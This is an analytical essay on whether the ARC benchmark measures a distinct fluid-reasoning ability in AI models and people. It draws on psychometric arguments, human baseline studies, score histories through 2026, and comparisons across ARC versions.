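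To place a new test among existing ones, psychologists check how it correlates with them. It should correlate with other measures of the same ability (convergent validity) and less with measures of different abilities (discriminant validity). For example, *Graph Mapping* reports that a new reasoning test correlated at 0.61 on average with three established tests of fluid reasoning, but only at 0.41, still well above zero, with three tests of working memory.

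### When everything improves at once

A sample of AI models usually covers several years, during which models improved at almost everything. This can make unrelated abilities look closely related.

Suppose a model's scores on two tests are

score on test A = progress + a
score on test B = progress + b

where progress depends only on the model's release date, and a and b are unrelated abilities, each with a variance of 1. Among models released on the same day, the two scores don't correlate at all. But if the sample covers enough years for progress to have a variance of 4, their correlation is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. If all the release dates fall in a window a quarter as long, the variance of progress is only 0.25, and the correlation falls to 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.2. The abilities are the same in both samples.

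One remedy is to compare each model's score with the score predicted from its release date, then check whether models that beat the prediction on one test also beat it on another. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* did this for five benchmarks, not including ARC, and the average correlation fell only from 0.82 to 0.71. So a steady upward trend over time can't explain most of the relationship between those benchmarks.

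Removing the release-date trend can also remove evidence of a general ability. Release date is a proxy for things like better training methods and more computing power. If a new training method improves one general ability, all scores will rise together, and that shared rise is part of the trend being removed.

Model size raises the same problem. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies was largely a proxy for size. It proposes a model in which size influences a system's abilities, which in turn influence its scores, rather than counting as an ability itself.

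### Floors, ceilings and odd samples

A benchmark is of little use in a factor analysis if nearly all models fail it or nearly all master it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* measures how informative a benchmark is at a given date by the spread of scores among models from around that time. Benchmarks lose this spread at different times, so researchers have to keep changing the set of tests they analyse.

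A floor effect can also make a test seem to measure a separate ability when it doesn't. For example, ten models might have general ability from 1 to 10 and take an ARC-like test so hard that the nine weakest score 0% and the strongest scores 50%. Their scores depend only on general ability, but the correlation between the two is only 0.52. Among the nine weakest models, the correlation is undefined because they all have the same score.

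Choosing only similar models has a milder effect. Suppose the correlation between ARC and general ability is 0.8 across all models, and a researcher studies only leading models, whose general ability has half the standard deviation. General ability now contributes 0.64 / 4 = 0.16 to the variance of ARC scores, while everything else still contributes 0.36. The correlation falls to √(0.16 / 0.52), or about 0.55. Studying only recent leading models reduces the problem of release dates, but it can make ARC look more separate from general ability than it is.

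AI models also aren't a random sample. Companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, and they often know which benchmarks people will use to judge those models. Many models are near-copies of one another. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes an analysis that started with 3,862 models and kept 591, partly because many were redundant.

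Selection can change the correlation between two abilities, or even reverse it. Suppose a company releases a model if it is excellent at either coding or puzzles, and the two abilities are unrelated. Any released model that is weak at coding must be excellent at puzzles, so the two abilities will be negatively correlated among released models.

Practice may be the most serious complication for ARC, because some developers may have trained their models on similar puzzles much more than others. Pooling these models would be a bit like pooling the Swedish applicants, who had different opportunities to learn. ARC would look more separate from other tests, but that separation would partly reflect each developer's interest in ARC.

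### One ability, or many that improve together?

Even a very strong general factor doesn't show why scores are correlated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* distinguishes the statistical fact that scores rise and fall together from the theory that a single ability causes this. In human psychology, rival explanations include that different tests draw on overlapping sets of smaller processes, and that separate abilities help one another develop. *Intelligence and Cognitive Development* similarly warns that a factor doesn't necessarily correspond to any particular mental process.

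In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham describes two possibilities for AI models. In one, which he calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can improve only that ability, and when they do, the model gets better at everything.

In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and developers have to work on each one separately. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of them at once. The scores still rise together, roughly as they would in the deep world.

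AI history includes examples of both. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, couldn't do anything else, as we'd expect in the contingent world. Early large language models learned to predict text and turned out to be good at many language tasks that had previously needed specialised systems, which looks more like the deep world.

Burnham leans slightly towards the contingent explanation for current models, partly because a smaller pattern in the scores seems to reflect Anthropic's priorities for its Claude models. He thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, but notes that such data could still improve performance elsewhere.

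ARC could look separate from other benchmarks in the contingent world, but every other ability would be separate too, so ARC wouldn't be special. To show that ARC measures something other benchmarks miss, its supporters need a mixed picture, in which most benchmarks share one ability while ARC and other tests of new problems depend on another. The three explanations predict different results:

| What researchers could observe | One underlying ability | Many unrelated abilities | ARC taps a distinct ability |
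|---|---|---|---|
| A developer trains a model further on mathematics and code only | ARC scores rise too | ARC scores barely move | Most other benchmarks rise, and ARC lags behind |
| A developer trains a model further on ARC-like puzzles only | Everything rises or nothing does | Only ARC scores rise | ARC and other tests of new problems rise together |
| Models take a test of new problems without grids | General capability predicts the scores | No earlier score predicts them well | ARC scores predict them better than general capability does |
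| Researchers compare models of the same date and size | Models that are good at other tasks are good at ARC | ARC scores are unrelated to other scores | ARC scores go most closely with scores on other tests of new problems |

These are extreme cases, and the truth could easily lie between them. For example, mathematics training might help a little with ARC, and ARC training might help with other visual puzzles but not verbal ones. Measuring how much improvement carries over is therefore more informative than checking whether any does.

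Training experiments would provide stronger evidence than correlations, because the researcher controls what changes. A model may improve at mathematics and ARC in the same year because its developer worked on both. But if researchers train one copy of a model on mathematics and leave another copy unchanged, any difference in their ARC scores must come from the mathematics training or from chance.

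Burnham suggests a test that requires no training. Researchers could find an unusual benchmark that models haven't seen during training and check whether general capability predicts their scores. He notes that this is hard because outsiders don't know what the models saw, so they can't tell which benchmarks would be unusual for them. He also suspects that benchmarks attract attention when leading models do badly on them, so the well-known ones may be a biased sample. This concern applies especially to ARC because of how ARC Prize chooses its tasks.

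## Does ARC behave like a test of fluid intelligence in people?

Chollet presented ARC as, among other things, an intelligence test for people, similar in format to Raven's Progressive Matrices. If it tests fluid intelligence, people's scores should be fairly consistent from task to task, and practice or technical training shouldn't raise them much. Above all, people who do well on ARC should also do well on established tests of fluid intelligence. There is decent evidence about consistency and practice, but apparently none about how ARC scores relate to scores on those tests.

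### How people do on the original puzzles

The largest human study, *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), recruited 1,729 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. After a tutorial and a quiz, most participants tried five tasks, picked at random from either the 400 public training tasks or the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1. They drew their answers in a grid editor, with no time limit on any task. They had three attempts per task and learned after each one only whether it was correct.

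On average, people solved 76.2% of the training tasks and 64.2% of the evaluation tasks. Many participants dropped out, including 242 of the 946 who had evaluation tasks. The evaluation average would have been 55.9% if the dropouts had failed every task they skipped, and 68.9% if they had solved them all. Of the 800 tasks, 790 were solved by at least one person, although only about ten to twelve people tried each one.

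Wrong answers were often close to correct. About 70% had the correct grid dimensions, and those differed from the right answer in roughly a fifth of the cells on average. Around one wrong answer in ten was a copy of a grid already on the screen, usually the test input.

A second attempt raised people's average on the evaluation tasks from 47.8% to 60.2%, an improvement of about a quarter. Two AI systems from 2024 improved by 7% and 9%. LeGris and colleagues conclude that people are better at learning from minimal feedback. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because one of the systems, built on GPT-4o, chose its answers by a vote among thousands of programs it had generated, so it doesn't seem to have had any feedback to learn from.

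### Do some people consistently do better?

A test can measure an ability only if the same people tend to do well across its tasks. They seem to in the H-ARC data, where 33.8% of people solved every evaluation task they tried and 16.7% solved none. If everyone had the same 64.2% chance of solving a random evaluation task, about 11% would solve all five of their tasks and 0.6% would solve none. Some of the difference probably comes from people who gave up after a task or two.

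*Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (Ahn, Do and colleagues, 2026) provides cleaner evidence because each person tried many more tasks. The researchers gave 75 of the public training tasks to each of 40 people from a university job board, with an experimenter supervising over Zoom. The participants solved 89.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 10.2 percentage points. If they had all been equally able, luck would have produced a standard deviation of at most about 3.5 points. Luck therefore explains only about an eighth of the variance, which implies a reliability of nearly 0.9.

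It's less clear why some people consistently do better than others. They may reason better, but they could also have more patience, better eyesight or more skill with the grid editor. Ahn and colleagues also tested 220 people on Mechanical Turk, who averaged 80.1% on the same tasks, with individual scores from 13.7% to 100%. In this larger group, people did worse on tasks whose rules the researchers had independently rated as complex (a correlation of 0.61 between complexity and difficulty). The size of the grid, the number of colours and the number of edits needed were almost unrelated to difficulty.

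This is good evidence that people mostly fail a task because they don't find the rule, which explains why some tasks are harder than others. It doesn't explain why some people score higher, because a careless person might do worse on every task, whatever made the tasks hard.

People also tend to make the same mistakes. In one task that required completing a rotating pattern, 71 people gave one of three common wrong answers on their first attempt, and only 54 gave the right one. Ahn and colleagues attribute such errors to shared assumptions about which rules are likely. Doing well on ARC may therefore depend partly on sharing the designers' sense of which rule is natural.

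### Practice, occupation and education

Chollet expected that practising on the public tasks wouldn't improve people's scores on new ones, but said this needed testing. Ahn and colleagues gave their online participants the tasks in random order and found no benefit from practice. As the session went on, people started drawing their answers sooner but became slightly less accurate. The researchers think this fits a test of fluid intelligence, which short-term training seems to improve very little. But the sessions lasted up to two hours, so tiredness could have hidden a small benefit.

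ARC Prize tested ARC-AGI-2 on 407 members of the public, who tried about 33 test grids each on average. It asked about their occupation, industry, technical experience, programming, mathematics and puzzle-solving, and found no clear, statistically significant relationship between any of these and performance. It concluded that the tasks test general problem-solving rather than specialised skills. The factors it names don't include education level.

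With that many people and grids, a large advantage for programmers would probably have shown up, so the lack of one is fairly good evidence against the worry that ARC favours people who have learned logical operations through programming.

But the result counts slightly against the claim that ARC measures fluid intelligence. If good reasoners tend to acquire more knowledge, as Cattell's investment theory says, people with strong mathematical backgrounds should do at least a little better on ARC. Even participants' own reports of their puzzle-solving ability didn't predict their scores, though those reports may have been too crude. The lack of a relationship between occupation and ARC scores also doesn't show what the scores depend on.

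### What "humans solve 100%" means

ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. This figure mostly reflects how ARC Prize selected the tasks, and it doesn't mean a typical person would get a perfect score.

For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize tested candidate tasks on people in supervised 90-minute sessions, paying them $115 to $150 plus $5 per correct task. LeGris and colleagues paid $10 with a possible $1 bonus. A candidate task went forward only if at least two people solved at least one of its test grids within two attempts. On average, about nine or ten people tried each task, according to the *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report*.

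A fairly hard task can pass this filter. Suppose each person has a 20% chance of solving a task and ten people try it. The chance that at least two succeed is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ ≈ 62%

So a task that four in five people would fail still has a better than even chance of being included, and ARC Prize can then truthfully say that humans have solved it.

The filter also makes people look a little better than they are, because it rejects tasks on which they happened to be unlucky. Among tasks like this one, with a true success rate of 20%, those that pass have an average success rate of about 28% in the trial. Real ARC-AGI-2 tasks are mostly easier, so the bias is probably small overall. People succeeded on 62% of their attempts at all the candidate grids, and on 66% for the tasks that ARC Prize kept.

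Both The Decoder and Vahdati and colleagues report that an average test-taker scored 60% on ARC-AGI-2 and that panels of experts solved 100% of the tasks. But ARC Prize's own paper describes the people who solved the tasks as non-experts from the general public.

ARC-AGI-3 used a similar procedure. ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco on 414 candidate games, with ten people trying each game. It considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of the ten finished every level, though six or more people finished many games. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives no average score for individual players. Since the human baseline leaves out players who didn't finish a level, an average person would probably score below 100%.

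The table compares individual averages with what the whole group managed. The figures for the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks are for two attempts, the official limit.

| Tasks | Test-takers | Average person | At least one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, public training | 783 online workers | 72.6% | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation | 946 online workers | 60.2% | 97.8% |
| ARC-AGI-1, private | 2 testers | 97% and 98% (individual scores) | 100% |
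| ARC-AGI-2 | 407 members of the public | 60% | 100%, by selection |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 486 members of the public | not given | 100%, by selection |

The two people who tested the private tasks shouldn't be treated as average. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that ARC Prize gives no further information about them and that they were probably not representative.

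Comparisons between AI and people depend heavily on which human figure we use. A model that scores 80% on ARC-AGI-2 is well above the average test-taker, but far below the 100% that Vahdati and colleagues list as human performance on all three versions. The average is the better comparison if we want to know whether a model outperforms a typical person. The group figure of 100% shows that the tasks are solvable, but an AI system has to match the best efforts of several people to reach it.

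We can't tell from either figure whether ARC measures fluid intelligence. Humans would also have solved 100% of a set of crossword clues if ARC Prize had chosen them with the same filter.

### The missing comparison with intelligence tests

The most direct check would be to give the same people ARC and an established test of fluid intelligence and see how closely the scores correlate. LeGris and colleagues don't report giving an intelligence test. Ahn and colleagues discuss Raven's matrices as a measure of fluid intelligence but don't report Raven's scores for their participants. ARC Prize reports no such comparison in its papers on the second and third versions.

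No published study seems to report a correlation between people's scores on ARC and on Raven's, an IQ battery or a test of working memory, though a small one may exist in the psychology literature. This gap is surprising, because ARC has been public since 2019 and its makers say it measures fluid intelligence.

This gap wouldn't be very hard to fill. Ahn and colleagues have shown that people can get through dozens of ARC tasks in two hours, and that their scores are reliable enough to compare with scores on other tests. A correlation of about 0.6 between ARC and established reasoning tests would be similar to the result for the new reasoning test in *Graph Mapping*, while a correlation of 0.2 would be a serious problem for ARC Prize's claim.

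ARC-AGI-1 may be too easy to distinguish between very able people, since ARC Prize says people at the high end of intelligence solve over 97% of its tasks with little effort. ARC-AGI-2 would probably be a better test for them.

ARC would probably correlate well with Raven's, because both require people to find rules in visual patterns. For the same reason, a high correlation with Raven's alone wouldn't be enough to show that ARC measures fluid intelligence. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* cites a theory of intelligence that requires reasoning tests to cover words, numbers and figures. The paper argues that ARC and Raven's mostly test perceptual abstraction, while science and mathematics depend on conceptual abstraction.

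Studies of young children could test Chollet's claim that ARC puzzles need only core knowledge. In *KiVA*, Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues (2024) gave children aged three to five simpler visual puzzles, in which they had to work out how an everyday object had changed and apply the same change to another object. The children did much better than the AI models in the study, so people can do some reasoning of this general kind before they start school. But the puzzles used familiar objects instead of abstract grids, so the study doesn't show that ARC relies only on early knowledge.

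### Why a human test may not carry over to machines

Some researchers already treat ARC as a test of fluid intelligence in AI. For example, *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency* (2025) uses language models' poor results on ARC as evidence that their fluid intelligence is limited. Even a perfect correlation with Raven's in people wouldn't justify that inference, because a test can measure different abilities in people and machines.

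Suppose, for simplicity, that an ARC score is the sum of reasoning ability and practice with similar puzzles, and that the two are unrelated. Among people who have never seen ARC, practice is zero for everyone, so all the differences in their scores reflect reasoning. If practice has three times the variance of reasoning among AI models, reasoning accounts for only a quarter of the variance in their scores. The same test, scored the same way, would then measure mainly reasoning in people but mainly practice in models.

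Practice could still help models, despite the evidence that it doesn't help people. The participants in Ahn and colleagues' study had tried at most 75 tasks, whereas a developer can train a model on millions. *ARC-AGI-3* reports a sign that models have been trained on such tasks. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC or say which colours the numbers stood for. But the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. This suggests that ARC data were well represented in its training, though it doesn't show how much they raised its score.

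ARC Prize says that current models reason well only in areas where they have enough knowledge, while people's reasoning isn't limited in this way. If that is right, a person's ARC score could be a good predictor of how they would handle an unfamiliar problem in another field. A model's score would be a much weaker predictor, because the model might know a lot about grid puzzles and very little about the other field.

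The format can also change what a test measures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* gave models Raven's-style puzzles both as pictures and as strings of characters. It cites a human average of 81.4% for the picture version only. A model that reads the character version skips the visual work that people do, so comparing its score with the human average would be misleading. The same applies to ARC when people see coloured squares and models receive lists of numbers.

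*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) objects more generally to treating benchmark accuracy as a good proxy for underlying ability. So even if ARC were an excellent test of fluid intelligence in people, researchers would still have to validate it separately for AI models, starting with how models' ARC scores relate to their performance on other tasks.

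## Did ARC scores stay apart while AI improved on other benchmarks?

If ARC measures an ability that other benchmarks miss, AI models could improve on those benchmarks without improving on ARC. That is roughly what happened between 2020 and mid-2024. Since then, general-purpose models have gone from failing nearly all the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles to solving nearly all of them, and they made much the same progress on ARC-AGI-2 in less than a year.

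| Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0% (GPT-3, public tasks) | | |
| Mid-2024 | 5% (GPT-4o), 14% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | | |
| September 2024 | 18% (o1-preview) | | |
| December 2024 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the computing power (o3 preview) | | |
| May 2025 | 53% (o3 as released) | 3.0% (o3 as released) | |
| December 2025 | 90.5% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 54.2% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | |
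| February 2026 | 96.0% (Gemini 3 Deep Think) | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think) | |
| March 2026 | | | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6, as rescored in April) |
| July 2026 | | 92.5% | 30.16% (Claude Opus 5) |
| September 2026 | | 95.0% (GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's own table) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness) |
| November 2026 | | | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra, press report) |

The last figure comes from TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), published the day after OpenAI launched the model. The figure is comparable with the 62.7% only if it also came from the Standard harness, because GPT-6 Astra had already scored 99.9% with the other harness.

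### Four nearly flat years

From OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) to its GPT-4o (May 2024), published scores rose from 44% to 89% on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects), from about 5% to 77% on MATH (competition mathematics), and from 0% to 90% on HumanEval (short programming problems). Over the same period, published scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 0% to 5%.

Programs built specially for ARC did better but also improved slowly. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024), in *ARC Prize 2024*, give the best score on the private tasks as 20% in the first competition, in 2020, and 33% four years later. They concluded that AI systems had been memorising more and more data while their generality stayed "roughly static". When ARC Prize (2024) announced its competition that June, it was blunter: "More scale will not enable LLMs to learn new skills." (LLMs are large language models,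 such as GPT-4o.)

Flat scores would be weak evidence of a separate ability if ARC-AGI-1 were too hard for any computer program, but it wasn't. The 2020 program icecuber, which searched through combinations of simple grid operations and had no language ability, scored higher on the semi-private tasks than GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet did four years later. According to Chollet and colleagues, all the 2020 entries combined would have solved 49% of the private tasks.

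There was also some evidence that the models lacked a way to adapt during the test. A language model normally stays fixed after training, and Chollet and colleagues report that no fixed model that predicted the answer grid directly had scored above 11%. Teams that used test-time training, briefly retraining their model on each puzzle's demonstrations during the test, reached 53.5% and 55.5%. This fits Chollet's view that ARC, unlike a knowledge quiz, requires adapting to something new on the spot.

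The best argument in late 2024 that ARC measured a separate ability was that ARC scores had hardly risen during four years of rapid general progress in AI, that crude search did better on ARC than the best language models, and that the methods that helped on ARC weren't needed for other benchmarks.

Even then, the evidence didn't support a loading of zero. Better models scored slightly higher on ARC. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got nearly three times GPT-4o's score of 5%, without any new kind of training that we know of. Ryan Greenblatt's entry is stronger evidence against a zero loading. He had GPT-4o write thousands of short Python programs for each puzzle and kept the ones that reproduced the demonstrations, which raised its score to 43%. GPT-4o's programming skill, which ordinary benchmarks measured well, therefore helped a lot on ARC once someone found a way to use it.

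### What o3 changed

OpenAI's o3 is a reasoning model, trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. When its ARC results came out on 20 December 2024, Chollet wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated".

In Chollet's view, an ordinary language model stores millions of small programs that it picked up from human writing, and it responds to a prompt by fetching and running the one that fits. This works well on familiar problems but fails on a puzzle that needs a new combination of programs. Chollet thought the jump came from o3's ability to build such combinations by searching through many possible chains of reasoning for one that solved the task. He admitted that this was speculation about how o3 worked, but he was confident that the old approach would never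 have produced the same scores: "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results."

The 75.7% is probably too high a measure of what general reasoning contributed. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training tasks, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. OpenAI released a different o3 model in April 2025, which scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. We can't tell how much of the difference is due to practice on ARC and how much to computing power. Still, 53% is about ten times GPT-4o's score.

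o3's ARC score was enough to refute the claim that ARC scores were independent of general progress. OpenAI had built o3 as a general model, not a puzzle solver, and its mathematics and programming results also improved a great deal. Someone who believed that ARC measured a separate ability could still argue that it had done so until then, and that OpenAI had now found a way to train that ability.

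### A missing ability or a high threshold?

This reply is one of two plausible readings of the history. On this reading, language models before o1 couldn't put together new solutions, and reasoning training gave them that ability. The other reading is that ARC always depended on the same general capability as other benchmarks, but models needed a lot of it before their ARC scores rose.

ARC's scoring makes the threshold reading fairly natural. Suppose a puzzle takes eight steps, including reading the grid, finding the rule and filling in the cells, and a single mistake makes the answer wrong. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time solves 0.6⁸, or about 1.7%, of such puzzles. At 70% per step it solves 5.8%, and at 97% it solves 78%. The first improvement hardly changes the score and the second looks like a breakthrough, even though the model only became more reliable at each step.

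This also weakens the argument from icecuber. A conventional program makes no mistakes when it copies cells, so it solves every puzzle whose rule it can express. Language models may have found some of the same rules but made errors when writing out the grid.

The way ARC scores improved supports the view that the benchmark measures a separate ability that earlier models lacked. The big gains in late 2024 came from reasoning training and more computation while answering, not simply from larger models. Competition teams also made gains with small models, by having them adapt to each puzzle. If ARC measured only general capability, it would be a coincidence that such different methods of adaptation all worked so well when scaling up models had not.

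More computation during the test can't fully explain the gains, though, since using 172 times as much raised o3's score by only about 12 percentage points. In ARC Prize's published results for ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at its maximum reasoning setting under the Standard harness, but it did better with reasoning switched off (35.2%) than at the low setting (17.5%). The run without reasoning also cost almost twice as much as the run at maximum, so switching reasoning off doesn't necessarily reduce the computation over a whole game. Still, the score without reasoning suggests that Astra acquires much of what it needs during training.

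The readings differ on how much further larger models would have got without reasoning training. Companies changed their methods instead, so the score history can't really settle this. My guess is that both readings are partly right. Reasoning training improved something that models had been bad at, and ARC-AGI-1 was unusually sensitive to it. But the same training also raised scores in mathematics and programming, so ARC was not the only test that could detect the improvement.

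### How ARC compares with other hard benchmarks

By 2025 MMLU and similar tests were too easy for useful comparisons. Two harder tests are FrontierMath Tier 4, a small set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, and Humanity's Last Exam, a large collection of expert questions from many academic fields.

Scores rose similarly on ARC-AGI-2, which consists of coloured grids that most people can make sense of, and FrontierMath Tier 4, whose problems would take a specialist days. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% when Epoch launched it in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% for the model of the same name, on a problem set that Epoch had corrected in the meantime. The best OpenAI score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3.0% to 95.0% over about the same period.

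Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose more slowly. Leading models scored under 10% when it came out in January 2025, and Google reported 48.4% for Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026. The same model's 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 dates from that month. Vahdati and colleagues put Humanity's Last Exam among the benchmarks that models master by scaling up and not by reasoning in new ways. If so, its scores should have risen faster than ARC scores, but they rose more slowly.

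With ARC-AGI-3, ARC scores again lagged behind other benchmarks for a few months. Chollet (2026), the paper that introduced the games, reported that every frontier system scored below 1%. The next models hardly did better. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to the blogger ddxgz, who was relaying ARC Prize's analysis. Both models had improved on many other benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 7.8% under the Standard harness. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI says it was "puzzled" by this score, because the same model had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed.

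OpenAI attributes its model's low game score to the official harness, which it says discarded the model's earlier reasoning. It reports that keeping that reasoning, along with a setting that condenses long conversations, tripled the score. If that is right, the gap between proving new theorems and failing at a simple game is weaker evidence for a separate ability than it looks. OpenAI had an obvious interest in finding such an explanation, but GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness only weeks later, so the gap was closing even without the extra settings.

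Similar curves don't prove that two tests measure the same thing, since unrelated abilities also improve together if developers work on all of them at once. Chollet and colleagues reported that by 2025 several large companies had set up internal efforts to solve ARC. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) argues that ARC had become an optimisation target like any other, and that companies with enough incentive will work on such a target until they reach it.

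If that is correct, ARC scores may have stayed flat for four years partly because of a lack of interest. Before 2024, AI companies had strong commercial reasons to care about programming, but most had little reason to care about coloured grids.

### Why each new version starts with a gap

For each new version, ARC's designers choose tasks that current AI fails, so the low scores at launch are much weaker evidence of a fundamental gap in AI than people often assume.

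A new test can seem unrelated to a model's other abilities because its designers left out the puzzles the model could already solve. For example, 1,000 puzzles might all depend on the same general capability as every other benchmark. If the best model solved 700 of them and the designers published only the other 300, that model would score 0% on the new test. A few months later, a slightly better model might solve 800 of the original 1,000, including 100 of the 300 published, and score 33%. Scores would seem to fall from 70% to 0% and then jump to 33%, although performance on the full pool rose only from 70% to 80%.

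ARC Prize openly looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and Chollet wrote after o3 that we will know AGI has arrived when nobody can make such tasks any more. Moving to a format that models are bad at, such as games without instructions, selects for these tasks in much the same way as discarding the puzzles that models solve.

Other benchmarks also use questions selected to be hard for AI. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, excluded questions that leading models could already answer, so its low starting scores don't show that expert knowledge is a separate ability either.

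ARC-AGI-1 is a partial exception. Chollet published it in 2019, before GPT-3 existed, so he can't have chosen its tasks because large language models failed them. But benchmarks become famous partly because AI systems keep failing them. Researchers published many tests in those years, and AI systems quickly solved most of them. If they had solved ARC-AGI-1 in 2021, few people would now be asking whether it measures general intelligence.

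Both readings predict a gap at launch, so how long the gap lasts is more useful evidence. General-purpose models took five years to pass 75% on ARC-AGI-1 and 11 months on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, scores rose from under 1% to 62.7% in less than six months. If each new version measured an ability that ordinary AI development doesn't improve, we would expect the gaps to persist while scores on other benchmarks rose. Instead, they have been closing faster each time, although this is partly because companies now start working on a new version as soon as it appears.

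### Do the three versions test one ability?

ARC is three different tests, which could measure different things. The fullest comparison is a survey by Vahdati and colleagues that runs to February 2026. Their main finding is that every kind of system does worse on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, typically by a factor of two to three. They estimate that the average puzzle takes 2.7 steps in ARC-AGI-2, up from 1.3 in ARC-AGI-1, and so take the lower scores as a sign that all current methods share a basic weakness in combining several rules.

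The drop is much less uniform than that. The table lists nine systems for which the survey has scores on both versions. The last column shows the calculated score each would get if ARC-AGI-2 were simply a harder version of the same test.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Expected from a harder version of one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96.0% | 84.6% | 75% |
| Land's combination of three companies' models | 94.5% | 72.9% | 68% |
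| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | 68.8% | 62% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | 54.2% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.7% | 33.6% | 41% |
| Berman's evolving instructions | 79.6% | 29.4% | 33% |
| Pang's program library | 77.1% | 26.0% | 30% |
| Franzen's test-time training | 60.5% | 2.5% | 16% |
| Wang's hierarchical network | 40.3% | 5% | 8% |

The calculation uses odds, the ratio of puzzles solved to puzzles failed. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 90.5% of ARC-AGI-1, so its odds were 90.5 to 9.5, or about 9.5. If the new version divides every system's odds by eight, GPT-5.2 Pro's odds fall to about 1.2, which corresponds to a score of 54%. The factor of eight was chosen because it fits these systems well.

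This one number predicts eight of the nine scores to within ten percentage points. It also explains why strong systems seem to hold up while weak ones collapse, since the same increase in difficulty lowers a score of 96% by about 20 points and a score of 77% by 47. The increase in difficulty can account for this pattern even without what Vahdati and colleagues suspect, which is that money and computing power masked a missing ability in the leading models. The systems also rank in the same order on both tests, except that the bottom two swap places.

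So ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 probably measure much the same thing in AI systems. This conclusion calls for some caution because the survey mixes scores on public and hidden tasks, several of these systems run on similar underlying models, and Franzen's system did far worse than the calculation predicts. The result also doesn't identify the common ability, since practice with grids would improve scores on both.

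The extra steps don't fully explain the drop either. If each step were as reliable as before, going from 1.3 steps to 2.7 would have lowered the score of Pang's system from 77% to roughly 58%, but it scored 26%. The other changes to the puzzles probably mattered too.

There is less evidence for ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% on ARC-AGI-1, 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3, so the third version seems to differ from the first two in more than difficulty. The best AI system in the 2025 preview of its interactive games was StochasticGoose, a fairly simple network that learned by trial and error and scored 12.58%. Vahdati and colleagues conclude from this score that skill at static puzzles doesn't carry over to interactive ones. But StochasticGoose was built for the games, so its score is weak evidence about whether skill at static puzzles carries over to them.

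Opus 4.6 is better evidence for that conclusion, but squaring efficiency in the scoring formula makes low scores even lower, and only three of the papers in the survey report any ARC-AGI-3 result. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored at or near the top on both tests. It seems likely that the games test skills the grids don't, such as exploring and keeping track of a long sequence of moves, and that general-purpose models then acquired those skills quickly.

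The survey listed interactive learning as unsolved in February 2026, but three of its four authors have since reported a result that is a small piece of evidence against that pessimism. On 29 July, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* recorded a self-reported score of 100% on the 25 public games for a system by Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, at a cost of $2,986.

### Forecasts that relied on ARC

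People have used ARC scores to predict how fast AI would progress, and some of those predictions are now old enough to check.

ARC Prize's *3-Month Update* (2024) describes the competition as starting from the hypothesis that AGI needs new ideas and offering more than $1 million to anyone who could prove it wrong. The best score rose from 34% to 46% in those three months and to 55.5% by November, but nobody won the grand prize for reaching 85%. In December, o3 passed 85%, though not under the competition's rules, which limited computing power and required winners to publish their code.

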